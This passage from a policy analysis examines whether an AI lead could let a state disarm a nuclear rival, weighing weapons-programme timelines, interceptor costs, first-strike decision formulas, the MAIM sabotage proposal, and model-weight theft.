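| GPS ground control system | $3.7 billion | Cancelled at $6.27 billion, about ten years late |
| Golden Dome | $175 billion, finished in three years | Limited first phase due in 2028, second phase in 2035 |

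President Trump announced the early plan for Golden Dome in May 2025. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the CBO had put the price at $524 billion by then.

Officials dispute that Golden Dome is in trouble. In April 2026, a month after the Pentagon raised the program's budget by $10 billion, they said it was ahead of schedule and within budget (Edwards 2026, *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome*). By then Congress had provided about $22.9 billion of the $185 billion Guetlein expects to spend, El Cronista reports, and a better AI model wouldn't have changed how Congress voted. In August Guetlein warned that there would be "no Golden Dome" unless Congress made the money a priority, according to the headline of Novelly's report.

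These are peacetime programmes in a country that debates its budget publicly. A government that believed it was months from a decisive advantage, or from losing its deterrent, would spend faster and tolerate more failures. The records are therefore better evidence of which steps cause delay than of how long they would take in an emergency.

### When the hardware is already there

Fielding a capability can be much quicker when the sensors already exist and only the software is missing. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to run image-recognition software on drone video that its analysts had no time to watch. About eight months later, in December, intelligence units in the Middle East were using the first version, whose AI was primitive by today's standards.

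Maven also shows how much longer it takes an armed force to absorb a tool. It became a permanent programme with its own regular budget only in 2023. The early versions were useful because analysts could check their output and mistakes did little harm. An attacker planning a disarming strike would need something closer to the mature system, and it would have to work the first time.

The United States has a lot of hardware that better software might exploit. In the past few years the National Reconnaissance Office, its satellite intelligence agency, has put over 100 satellites into a new low-orbit network, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Zeroes in on Targeting from Orbit, but Timeline Unclear*. The Space Force says some of them can help track ground vehicles, although they weren't built mainly for that. If a new model could fill the gaps between passes by combining the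 satellites' data with other intelligence, part of the tracking problem would depend on software rather than on building new hardware.

Pimpale mentions the more radical possibility of turning the Starlink communications satellites into a radar constellation. He offers it as an example of a secret a state might keep, and doesn't show that it would work. Starlink's antennas and power supplies are designed for communications, so engineers would first have to establish whether echoes from the ground were strong enough to detect a truck. If they were, the attacker would already have thousands of satellites in orbit, and a rival would see no new launches.

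Hardware can still sit idle for years. Twenty-one GPS satellites carry equipment for a newer civilian signal that the ground system can't yet monitor. Monitoring it requires a software upgrade, which the Space Force hadn't contracted for by October 2026. AI would make such an upgrade faster to write, but the Space Force would still have to order it.

### Whether AI could make weapons ten times cheaper

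The strongest reply to the sceptics is that AI will change the schedules. Pimpale focuses on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the advantage. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no comparable AI, the advantage shifts to the defender.

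Pimpale's evidence comes partly from the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. He thinks AI could eventually do most of that work. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on producing and launching the rockets, which includes office work as well as welding, materials and components.

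Given those shares, a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Even if research and administration cost nothing, total spending would fall only by a factor of two to three. Reaching tenfold would also require production costs to fall by 68 to 80 percent.

Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that the price of a component often includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, spread over a small number of units. He expects bigger savings in defence, where firms write more documentation and pay for staff with security clearances.

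Some of the fall in cost would happen without better AI. A factory making 100,000 star trackers would spread the development cost over so many units that it would add almost nothing to the price of each. The rest of the price would be mostly materials, machines and testing, where AI engineers save less. A tenfold cut in the cost of some components looks plausible, but nobody has demonstrated a cut that large across whole weapons systems, and it remains a forecast.

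In the CBO's design, orbital interceptors would cost about $730 billion over 20 years, or about $94 million for each of the 7,800 places in orbit. The cost depends on the period because drag from the thin upper atmosphere could bring an interceptor down within about five years, so the owner has to keep replacing them. The table shows what Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would cost at the same rate.

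| Saving from AI | 100,000 interceptors over 20 years | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $9.4 trillion | $470 billion |
| Costs fall to a third | $3.1 trillion | $155 billion |
| Costs fall to a tenth | $940 billion | $47 billion |

A superpower could afford the constellation in the last row, which would take about 4 percent of the roughly $1.15 trillion defence bill the United States was debating for 2027. The option in the middle row would take more than 13 percent, which a government might pay only if it were sure of the result.

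Launch capacity is a constraint as well as price. If one rocket could carry 60 interceptors, as it can small communications satellites, putting 100,000 in orbit would take about 1,670 launches. That is nearly one a day for five years, or more than two a day for two years. Larger rockets would reduce the number of launches, but the programme would still be extremely conspicuous.

The exchange ratio also depends on how the other side responds. Pimpale's example pairs one interceptor with one missile. If the missile releases ten convincing decoys, the defence needs at least 11 interceptors. At his reduced price of $100,000 each, these cost $1.1 million, which cancels the advantage. Interceptors in orbit avoid the decoys, but the American Physical Society estimates that the defence would need 1,600 of them for each solid-fuel missile launched at the same time. Even at that price, stopping one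 more missile would cost $160 million.

That comparison understates what the state under attack must spend, because a first strike would destroy most of its missiles before launch. If the strike destroyed 99 percent of them, the state would have to build 100 missiles, at a cost of $100 million, for every one it expected to launch. The two sides would then spend roughly the same amount. These prices are illustrative, and real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million. But the example shows that cheap interceptors help an attacker mainly when its first strike has already destroyed nearly all of the other side's missiles.

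### Automated factories

Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, goes much further than Pimpale in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder considers what would happen if AI could do all the work people do, at a competitive cost. Such AI could also operate robots, so factories could produce their own workers. Output could then go into building more factories and robots, with no shortage of workers to staff them.

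Binder estimated how fast this could go using US government tables from 2017 that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An economy that reinvested everything and used 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. Even with the time needed to build factories, doubling would take well under two years. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, people freed from the other 19 could do it until production had grown 20-fold.

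Binder draws a military conclusion from this, that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is a serious reason to care about who leads. But the same arithmetic makes a lead of months much less impressive:

| Head start | Output doubles every year | Output takes four years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19% more | 4% more |
| 6 months | 41% more | 9% more |
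| 2 years | 300% more | 41% more |

The right-hand column is closer to how the process would begin. Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because robots and the machines that make them are scarce today. Electricity supply would double in about four years, and again in another two. An attacker hoping to use the boom for a disarming strike would therefore spend its first months competing for machine tools.

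Binder also assumes that the AI exists, while acknowledging that current systems are "not close" to it and that nobody knows whether it will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems right. The analysis makes it hard to dismiss rapid construction as physically impossible, but it doesn't include the time needed to test a new weapon or get crews to trust it.

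### What instant design would leave

Amdahl's law, which Pimpale cites as a limit on his own argument, can be turned into a rough test of weapons schedules. If a programme takes T years, design takes a share p of that time, and AI makes design s times faster, then

time remaining = T × (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Making design instant would cut a ten-year programme to three years if design took up 70 percent of the time, or to six years if it took up 40 percent. The next table, in years, also shows a weaker and a stronger form of AI help.

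| Design's share of a ten-year programme | Design three times faster | Design instant | Design instant, everything else twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.3 | 6 | 3 |
| 70% | 5.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |

If a programme would otherwise take ten years, AI would have to cut that time by 50 to 80 percent to meet Pimpale's estimate of two to five years. Five years is plausible if AI also speeds up production and paperwork. Finishing within six months would require a 95 percent cut.

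The Space Force ordered ten missile-warning satellites in May 2025, and design up to the final review takes up roughly a third of the time to first delivery. The satellites passed their preliminary design review in nine months, and the Space Force scheduled the final one for summer 2026, according to Defense News' *US Space Force clears design milestone, advances missile-warning constellation* (2026). The first delivery is due in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028, so design takes about 14 months out of at least 41. Even if it took no time, the first delivery would still be more than two years after the order.

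The law's limit holds only if the other steps take as long as they do now, and they could be shortened. Engineers could start production before the design was final, order parts early and build several versions at once. AI would make all of this easier to manage. Testing is harder to speed up. American homeland missile defence has had 20 intercept tests since 1999, fewer than one a year. At that pace, ten tests of a new interceptor would take about 13 years. Even at one a month they would take ten months, longer than most of the leads measured in 2026.

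Simulations could replace some tests if engineers already had good data about the real systems. For new equipment that has to work against an enemy's secret countermeasures, that data would mostly have to come from the tests.

### How much AI has sped up research so far

The clearest change is in programming. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company adopted in May. These are the companies' own accounts. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, since people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

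Amdahl's law limits the speedup here too. If writing code takes 40 percent of a research project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster. For the project to go ten times faster, AI would have to speed up the experiments and decisions as well.

Pimpale says AI is much less capable in electrical and mechanical engineering than in software, with weak vision and frequent mistakes in physical reasoning. He blames a shortage of training data, which he expects AI companies to fix, possibly quickly. He says reviews of AI in research mostly find deep knowledge and good step-by-step reasoning but little creativity. Binder is more optimistic about what AI will eventually be able to do, but reports that attempts to automate his own job have failed.

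Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers are nowhere near building systems that improve themselves without human help, but they would keep their conclusion even if they were wrong, because their argument depends on the steps outside the laboratory. Focusing on those steps seems right for nuclear weapons, because an AI company can test new code thousands of times in an afternoon, but a navy can't test a new underwater drone that often.

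There is no public estimate of how much time AI has saved on a weapons programme. An engineer on the missile-warning satellites credited "advanced digital tools" with helping to get the design ready, but didn't say what they were or how much time they saved. A reasonable guess is that AI has so far saved months on programmes that last years.

### How fast the target can respond

The target also has some fast options, but new silos and submarines take years. China started its desert silo fields in 2020 and took several years to build them, and most of the silos may still be empty. The US Navy ordered its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and won't receive it before 2028. Even with a good AI model, a state that waits for proof of a threat before ordering submarines will probably get them too late.

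Other responses take far less time. A government can order its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and confirm within days that most have left. Crews can change their routes, hiding places and radio habits just as quickly. Netting and crude decoys might take weeks or months, because factories have to make them and crews have to practise using them. These timings are judgements, since no state publishes such figures. Pimpale agrees that a defender could build decoys and tunnels relatively quickly. Tunnels surely take longer than the other measures, though.

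Quick measures also give a state time to finish the slow ones. Dispersing launchers wears out vehicles and crews and makes accidents more likely, so a government wouldn't want to do it for years, but it might need to do so only until new silos or better communications were ready. Decoys could also serve as a stopgap.

Pimpale argues that better AI will let the attacker defeat each countermeasure faster than the target can invent another. This is a good argument about software. If a model learns to recognise a decoy from its heat, the attacker can update every satellite's processing in a day, while the target has to rebuild the decoys. The argument is weaker when the attacker also needs new hardware, because the target then has years between one attack method and the next. Pimpale himself writes that ensuring retaliation tends to be much easier than actively defending against it.

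Months could matter even to a building programme in one case. Suppose AI cuts the attacker's programme to 36 months, and the target needs 60 months to restore its deterrent unaided but only 24 with an equally good model. The target finishes in time if it steals the model by month 12. If it waits until month 18, it may finish six months late, and each further month before the theft makes the vulnerability window a month longer.

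That example makes three demanding assumptions: the target has no quick countermeasure that works, it takes more than a year to develop an equally good model of its own, and the attacker meets its schedule. The lags between published models in 2026 were mostly four to seven months. If one country pulled much further ahead, the example would become more realistic, and the date of a theft would matter again.

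A rival also has to work out what the satellites it sees can do. Satellites are hard to hide after launch, but the Space Force doesn't announce each launch of its aircraft-tracking satellites, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the technical details of both tracking programmes are classified. A rival might count 500 new satellites and still not know whether they could follow a truck. The CBO notes that the effects of a missile shield also depend on how capable the adversary believes the shield is and how the adversary responds.

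### Each capability compared

The estimates below are judgements based on the evidence so far, and different assumptions could change most of them by a factor of two. They count from the month when the attacker first has a good enough model. They assume that the attacker already has forces and intelligence archives like those of the United States today, and moves with much more urgency than the programmes described above.

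| Capability | What limits it | Conversion time | Visibility to a rival | Would a theft some months earlier or later change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding launcher crews' habits in existing data | Gaps in the data, and trust in the result | 3 to 12 months | Very low | Yes, if the rival uses the model to find out what its own crews reveal |
| Attacking command networks | Access to closed systems, and no rehearsal | 3 to 12 months with access already in place, years without | Very low unless discovered | Yes, more than for any other row |
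| Following submarines from port using better predictions | Number and quietness of attack submarines | 6 to 18 months | Low to moderate | Possibly, for a small fleet such as China's |
| Telling warheads from decoys with existing sensors | Missing sensors and test data | 1 to 3 years | Low | Probably only a little |
| Tracking dispersed launchers continuously | Building, launching and checking satellites | 2 to 5 years, less if existing satellites will do | High, though the purpose may be unclear | Probably not, unless software can use satellites already in orbit |
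| Thousands of interceptors in orbit | Production, launches, testing and money | 4 to 10 years | Very high | No, unless the rival is years behind in AI |
| Searching whole oceans with drones and new sensors | Numbers, batteries and communication under water | 10 years or more | High | No |
| Warheads accurate enough to destroy silos | Already in service | None | Already known | No |
| A complete disarming strike | The slowest part the plan needs | 4 years or more if it needs orbital interceptors | As high as its most visible part | Only if everything except the software is already in place |

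## Whether a state would use the advantage, and how rivals would react

A state that built the capability to disarm a rival might not use it. A disarming strike would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons at another country without a rehearsal, and some leaders might refuse however good the intelligence was. But rivals couldn't count on that restraint, and the precautions they took could be dangerous even if the capability never worked.

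### What a leader would have to believe

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani asked listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president might doubt that the system was foolproof. Even if he believed it, he might not be sure enough to attack.

How sure he would need to be depends on what he hopes to gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper that applies game theory to the AI race, gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let p be the chance that a first strike destroys the whole arsenal, V the value of succeeding, D the harm from retaliation and I the cost of mounting the attack. The smallest prize that would make an attack worthwhile is then

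V = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

If I is small, a 50 percent chance of success means that the prize must be as large as the disaster. At 90 percent it need only be a ninth as large, and at 99 percent about a hundredth. A leader who really believed the 99 percent figure might not need much of a reason to attack. (The formula includes the people the attack would kill only if the leader counts them as a cost.)

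Restraint therefore depends heavily on doubt, which an AI system can't remove just by reporting high confidence. Suppose the president thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has hidden a few launchers well enough to fool the system. The system then reports that it has found them all. It would do so 95 percent of the time if nothing were hidden, and 80 percent of the time if the deception were working, because a successful deception leaves the list looking complete. The president's doubt should fall only from 20 percent to about 17 percent. If a strike would succeed 99 percent of the time with a complete list and fail with an incomplete one, its overall chance of success is about 82 percent. For the strike to be worthwhile, the gain from success would have to be at least about 22 percent as large as the loss from failure.

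Real leaders might be less careful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Horowitz argues that people often overestimate what a technology can do early on and trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. He cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. An adversary could also exploit that trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that leaders might rely too heavily on AI judgement in a crisis, even though clever manipulation can mislead current systems.

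Horowitz expects a few accidents or disappointments to create the opposite problem, a "trust gap", in which the technology is better than people think. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders that already worked well. People's beliefs about a technology come to match its performance only with experience.

An exclusive lead of six months leaves little time to gain experience with the system. The attacker would probably either rely on it before having enough evidence that it worked or let the lead run out while its advisers argued. Delay seems more likely in peacetime, and relying on the system too early seems more likely in a crisis where the president already expected a nuclear attack.

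### How AI helps the side that is hiding

Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that better computers won't give commanders a complete picture of the enemy. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, cites a 1996 prediction by the head of the US Air Force that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Missile trucks can still hide, even though that period has ended.

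The first of Geist's two reasons is that the data may be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. To decide which data to ignore, analysts need a theory that doesn't come from the data, since additional data may also be unreliable.

The second comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem takes as it grows. Many different arrangements of enemy forces could explain the same sensor readings. Extra readings rule out some arrangements but also make the calculation bigger. In the worst case, the computing needed grows faster than anyone can supply it, and the calculation could take too long to be useful for planning a strike.

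Lin points out two ways around this computing limit. Real battlefields may never present the worst case, and an approximate answer can take far less computing than the best one. Approximation is good enough for finding most of an enemy's tanks, but a disarming strike must find every launcher. Still, nobody has shown that finding 132 missile trucks is one of the impossible cases, and Winter-Levy isn't sure about going as far as Geist. The argument about unreliable data is stronger, because it would hold even with unlimited computing power.

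AI can also make the data less reliable. Karadeniz (2025), in *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar tricks. Geist calls these systems "fog-of-war machines." An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that such a system could splice false images into a satellite feed or imitate key people in a country's nuclear chain of command.

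Lin notes that the defender has an advantage here because it knows its own forces and can test each trick against its own simulated attack. The attacker has to guess which tricks it will meet. But deception can also help the attacker. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists fog-of-war machines among the technologies that some people expect to give the leading state a decisive advantage. An attacker could use one to hide its preparations, for example by making a crisis deployment look like an exercise.

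Overall, deception probably makes a deliberate first strike less likely, because it adds to doubts that a calculating leader can't get rid of. The Modern War Institute expects decisive leads in the contest between hiders and finders to be short and hard to recognise at the time. It adds that this uncertainty could encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying.

### Whether partial success is worth having

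This report has so far counted a first strike as a failure if one submarine survives. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study nuclear strategy agree. They see little point in being able to destroy nine-tenths of Russia's or China's warheads, because the United States would still be devastated if the other tenth got through. American governments have long favoured damage limitation instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

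A state makes a political choice when it decides how much destruction it must prevent to count as having limited the damage. Glaser and Fetter (2016) trace the threshold to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the early 1960s, who defined "assured destruction" as killing 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. They cite a later estimate, which includes deaths from fire, that 40 one-megaton warheads could kill 20 percent of Americans.

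That estimate can be roughly applied to the most optimistic case for the attacker, in which CSIS thought an American strike in the 2030s might leave China with fewer than 30 warheads of 425 kilotons. The area a warhead destroys grows with roughly the two-thirds power of its yield, so 30 of these would destroy about as much area as 17 one-megaton warheads. If deaths rose in proportion to the number of warheads, these 30 would kill about 8.5 percent of Americans, or 29 million people. The real figure would probably be higher, because China would aim its first few warheads at the largest cities. By McNamara's standard, the United States would have limited the damage, but it's hard to imagine a president choosing this outcome unless the alternative looked even worse.

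According to Global Security Review, supporters of damage limitation argue that deterrence might fail unexpectedly, and that it would be irresponsible to have no means of reducing the harm. They also think this ability makes American promises to allies more believable, since a president might hesitate to defend Japan if doing so meant losing 100 cities. Lieber and Press add that a government losing a conventional war could be tempted to use nuclear weapons to stop the fighting, and that the United States needs a credible way to destroy those weapons first.

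Glaser and Fetter argued in 2016 that such a capability would have some value against China, but not much. American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, should be enough to stop China winning a major war, and the risk of the war turning nuclear would deter China further. But they saw large drawbacks. If China feared losing its missiles, it might use a few early in a crisis, give local commanders more authority or make a mistake under pressure. The two countries would also spend heavily on an arms race that made a crisis more likely.

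Green and Long replied that in an extended arms race, damage limitation would be far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter thought, and could contribute vitally to American strategy. China's nuclear buildup since then has weakened their case. Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast that China would have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030, and it already has launchers for 475, though many of its silos may be empty. *Two Myths about Counterforce*, published in War on the Rocks, concludes that Russian and Chinese forces will remain so survivable that striking them first wouldn't meaningfully limit the damage, and that the United States should stop targeting them. But China's conventional forces have also grown, which makes it harder to rely on Glaser and Fetter's claim that the United States can protect its allies without damage limitation.

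Much of the dispute is over whether a capability would reduce the deaths in a war by more than it raised the chance of one. Expected deaths are the chance of war multiplied by the deaths if it happens, so a capability that halves the deaths but doubles the chance of war leaves expected deaths unchanged. Cutting the number of surviving warheads by 90 percent reduces deaths by less than 90 percent, since the remaining warheads would be aimed at the biggest cities. An increase of less than tenfold in the chance of war would therefore be enough to cancel the benefit. Nobody can measure the effect on the chance of war, which is probably why the argument has lasted so long.

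Whether a government would value partial success matters for AI because partial success is much easier than total success. A model that exposes a third of China's launcher crews by their habits is almost worthless as a weapon to a government that would strike only if it could destroy the whole arsenal. But if the government wants to limit the damage China could do in a nuclear war, the model is useful as soon as it works, and it might need to work for only a few months. China has to plan for an American government that would value limiting the damage.

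### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them against the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack. They also didn't want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

American leaders also had military reasons not to attack, because their nuclear monopoly didn't give them a reliable way to win. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and around 50 in 1948. The Soviet army might have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe. In May 1949 an American military review, the Harmon report, judged that bombing 70 Soviet cities wouldn't by itself force the Soviet Union to surrender.

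American leaders also did not think that time was running out. Their intelligence services thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, four years later than they actually did. Leaders who expect their advantage to last several more years have little reason to take the risk of using it immediately.

A state with an AI lead would have more to fear from attacking than the United States did in 1948, when the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russia now has thousands of warheads and China has hundreds. The state would also have more to gain, because an American attack in 1948 would have prevented a future danger, while an attacker today might hope to remove one that its people have lived with for decades.

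The end of an AI lead would also be harder to detect than the end of the American nuclear monopoly. According to the Modern War Institute, American and British weather aircraft carried paper filters that picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test, but some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. Nothing similar would reveal that a rival had trained or stolen an equally good model. A leader might still believe in the advantage months after it had ended, or rush to use it when it would have lasted another year.

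The US nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s shows that a country can leave a large military advantage unused. It is weaker evidence of what a leader would do with a dependable way to disarm a rival, because Truman never had one.

### Threats and the nuclear taboo

The early nuclear years offer little encouragement to a state that hopes to gain from its advantage without attacking. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, even though only the United States had nuclear weapons. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but it supplied the city by air and didn't openly threaten to use the bomb. The American monopoly may still have discouraged Soviet pilots from shooting down the transport planes.

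Economic superiority hasn't worked much better against nuclear states. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet have little ability to coerce it. An AI-enabled advantage would be different if it removed the rival's ability to retaliate. But the rival would have to believe it couldn't retaliate, and demonstrating a cyber weapon or a tracking method would help the rival counter it.

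The rival would also need some assurance that giving in would end the demands. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such assurances are hard to believe. A country that has become far more powerful may no longer fear the penalties that once made it keep its promises. Its leaders may change, or the same leaders may want more once they can get it. A government that expected another demand after every concession might prefer to resist while it still had some missiles.

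Patell and Guest don't think the problem is hopeless. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Modest steps that increase one of these doubts might be enough to prevent a war. The promises may only need to last until the rival catches up.

Another source of restraint is the nuclear taboo, the belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong whatever the military benefit. No state has used one in war since August 1945. The taboo may be weaker among the public than that record suggests. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear attack on an Iranian city to save the lives of 20,000 American soldiers. More accurate weapons with little fallout could weaken the taboo further by making it easier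 for leaders to see an attack as humane. The taboo also barely applies to hacking a command network, which is among the capabilities an attacker could develop fastest.

### How fear of a window can do harm

A state may act dangerously if it merely fears losing its deterrent. Patell and Guest argue that even if a decisive AI advantage is technically impossible, a rival that fears one might start a war to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if a government believes a rival can locate its weapons, it has to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously and keep its nuclear forces ready to fire sooner.

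Governments also have a good reason to react early, since new silos and submarines take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI speeds up science and technology enough, a state building at that pace might not be able to stay ahead of new ways to defeat its forces. A cautious government would start building before it had proof of a threat, but to a rival this looks much like an arms race. If China adds 300 warheads in case AI exposes its launchers, American planners may want more warheads to cover the new targets.

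Inexpensive precautions can also be dangerous. Winter-Levy lists driving missile trucks faster, cutting radio contact with crews and letting lower-ranking commanders order a launch. Each could protect a deterrent but makes an accident more likely. Suppose a frightened state keeps its missiles on higher alert for ten years, and this raises the yearly chance of a mistaken launch from one in 1,000 to one in 200. The chance of a mistaken launch during the decade would rise from about 1 percent to about 5 percent, even if a rival's AI never found any of the state's launchers.

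Horowitz argues that states with the least secure deterrents are the most likely to take risks with AI. A country confident that it can retaliate has little reason to automate its warning or launch systems. North Korea, or perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate because it fears losing its leaders or weapons before it can respond. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction. An automated system, or an officer who trusted the machine more than Petrov did, might have passed on the warning.

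If Horowitz is right, a country that makes its rival feel vulnerable also puts itself at greater risk. But Horowitz also gives reasons to doubt this. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they can control, so they may be slow to automate anything nuclear. Faster warning could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz acknowledges that AI is too new in this area for anyone to test these arguments against evidence.

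Nuclear states have taken different positions on automating nuclear decisions. China, France, Britain and the United States have all said that they won't integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of those decisions. According to the Modern War Institute, Russia has been more ambiguous. It reportedly still maintains the Perimeter retaliation system, and it is the only country to have said it is willing to deploy a fully autonomous nuclear weapon, the Poseidon underwater drone. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately".

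Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, Russia and China are also seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals, including by deploying more long-range weapons. Kimball adds that the Trump administration hasn't engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START expired in February.

Fear of AI probably didn't start this build-up. China began its desert silo fields in 2020, well before most governments took frontier AI seriously, and Russia has for years designed weapons to get around American missile defences. Fear of AI would add to existing pressures at a time when no treaty limits how many warheads either side can deploy.

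### Sabotaging a rival's AI projects

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent could try to stop its rival from developing AI that could undermine that deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers will do this, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to build an AI system powerful enough to dominate its rivals, they would disable the project. Knowing that a bid for dominance would probably fail, each state would hold back, much as nuclear states hold back from attacking each other.

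*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting a model to destroying data centres or the factories that supply AI chips. The regime would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that no AI developer can currently prevent sabotage or a missile strike by a well-resourced state.

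The proposal borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, but the two work quite differently.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | An attack that is under way or has already happened | A judgement that a rival's AI is becoming too powerful |
| How clear the trigger is | Usually clear, though false alarms have happened | Unclear, because much of the progress happens in software |
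| What the response does | Destroys the other country | Delays its AI project |
| What the other side can do next | Very little | Repair the damage, move the work and protect it better |

The unclear trigger may be the biggest weakness. Nobody is likely to know exactly when a rival reaches a dangerous level of AI, so a state might wait too long or attack a project that posed no threat.

A physical attack on a data centre in America or China would also risk nuclear war. Winter-Levy doubts that leaders would see that danger as equal to the danger of a rival winning the AI race, because they know what a nuclear war would look like but have much less idea what life would be like if a rival won, or whether it would be so bad. Cyber sabotage is safer, but it may do less damage, and a developer can keep copies of the model's weights elsewhere.

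Even so, a delay could be worth having. If the leader is four to seven months ahead, sabotage that delays it by three months removes roughly half of its lead. Sabotage works best while the leader is still training the model. Once the weights exist, the leader could use them to reanalyse old satellite images on computers in many places, and a rival might not know. Sabotage is therefore better suited to stopping a years-long building programme than to stopping a software advantage where a few months could matter.

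Other critics doubt that states would need such a threat. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts MAIM with Geist's view that AI will strengthen deception, in which case nuclear deterrence could hold anyway. Patell and Guest object that the case for MAIM overlooks how states could build trust by showing restraint. They also note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war is, and that Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate is near the high end.

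### Whether stealing the weights would restore the balance

A rival can remove an AI lead without a physical attack by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that as long as developers can't stop a determined state from doing this, no country is likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the others. On this view, better security at an AI company could make the world less stable by giving one state a longer lead. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives to ordinary users.

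The opposing view is that a state that steals the model can use it to attack as well as to defend itself. Whether the offensive or defensive use matters more depends partly on whether the leader has protected its own forces. The table returns to the hypothetical software case, in which the leader's capability works in month 3 and the rival notices in month 6. It assumes that the thief also needs three months to turn the model into a weapon, and that either side needs three months to protect itself with the model's help.

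| Case | Rival exposed | Leader exposed | Both exposed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | months 3 to 18 | never | never |
| Theft in month 2, leader protects itself from the start | months 3 to 9 | never | never |
| Theft in month 2, leader starts protecting itself in month 6 | months 3 to 9 | months 5 to 9 | months 5 to 9 |

In the middle row, the theft helps the rival, and the leader loses little except its advantage. In the bottom row, both states are vulnerable to a disarming strike for four months. This may be the most dangerous arrangement, because each has a reason to strike before the other does.

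The formula for the smallest worthwhile prize shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, with an 82 percent chance of success, the prize had to be worth about 22 percent of the disaster. Now suppose the leader thinks there is a chance q that the rival will carry out a successful first strike if the leader waits. Ignoring the cost of the attack, the smallest prize becomes

V = (1 − p − q) × D ÷ p

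If q is 10 percent, a leader would gain by attacking as long as the prize is worth more than about 10 percent of what the disaster would destroy. If q is 18 percent, attacking and waiting are equally good choices even when the prize is worth nothing. Real leaders don't make decisions by formula, but this incentive to attack is why mutual vulnerability in a crisis frightens strategists so much.

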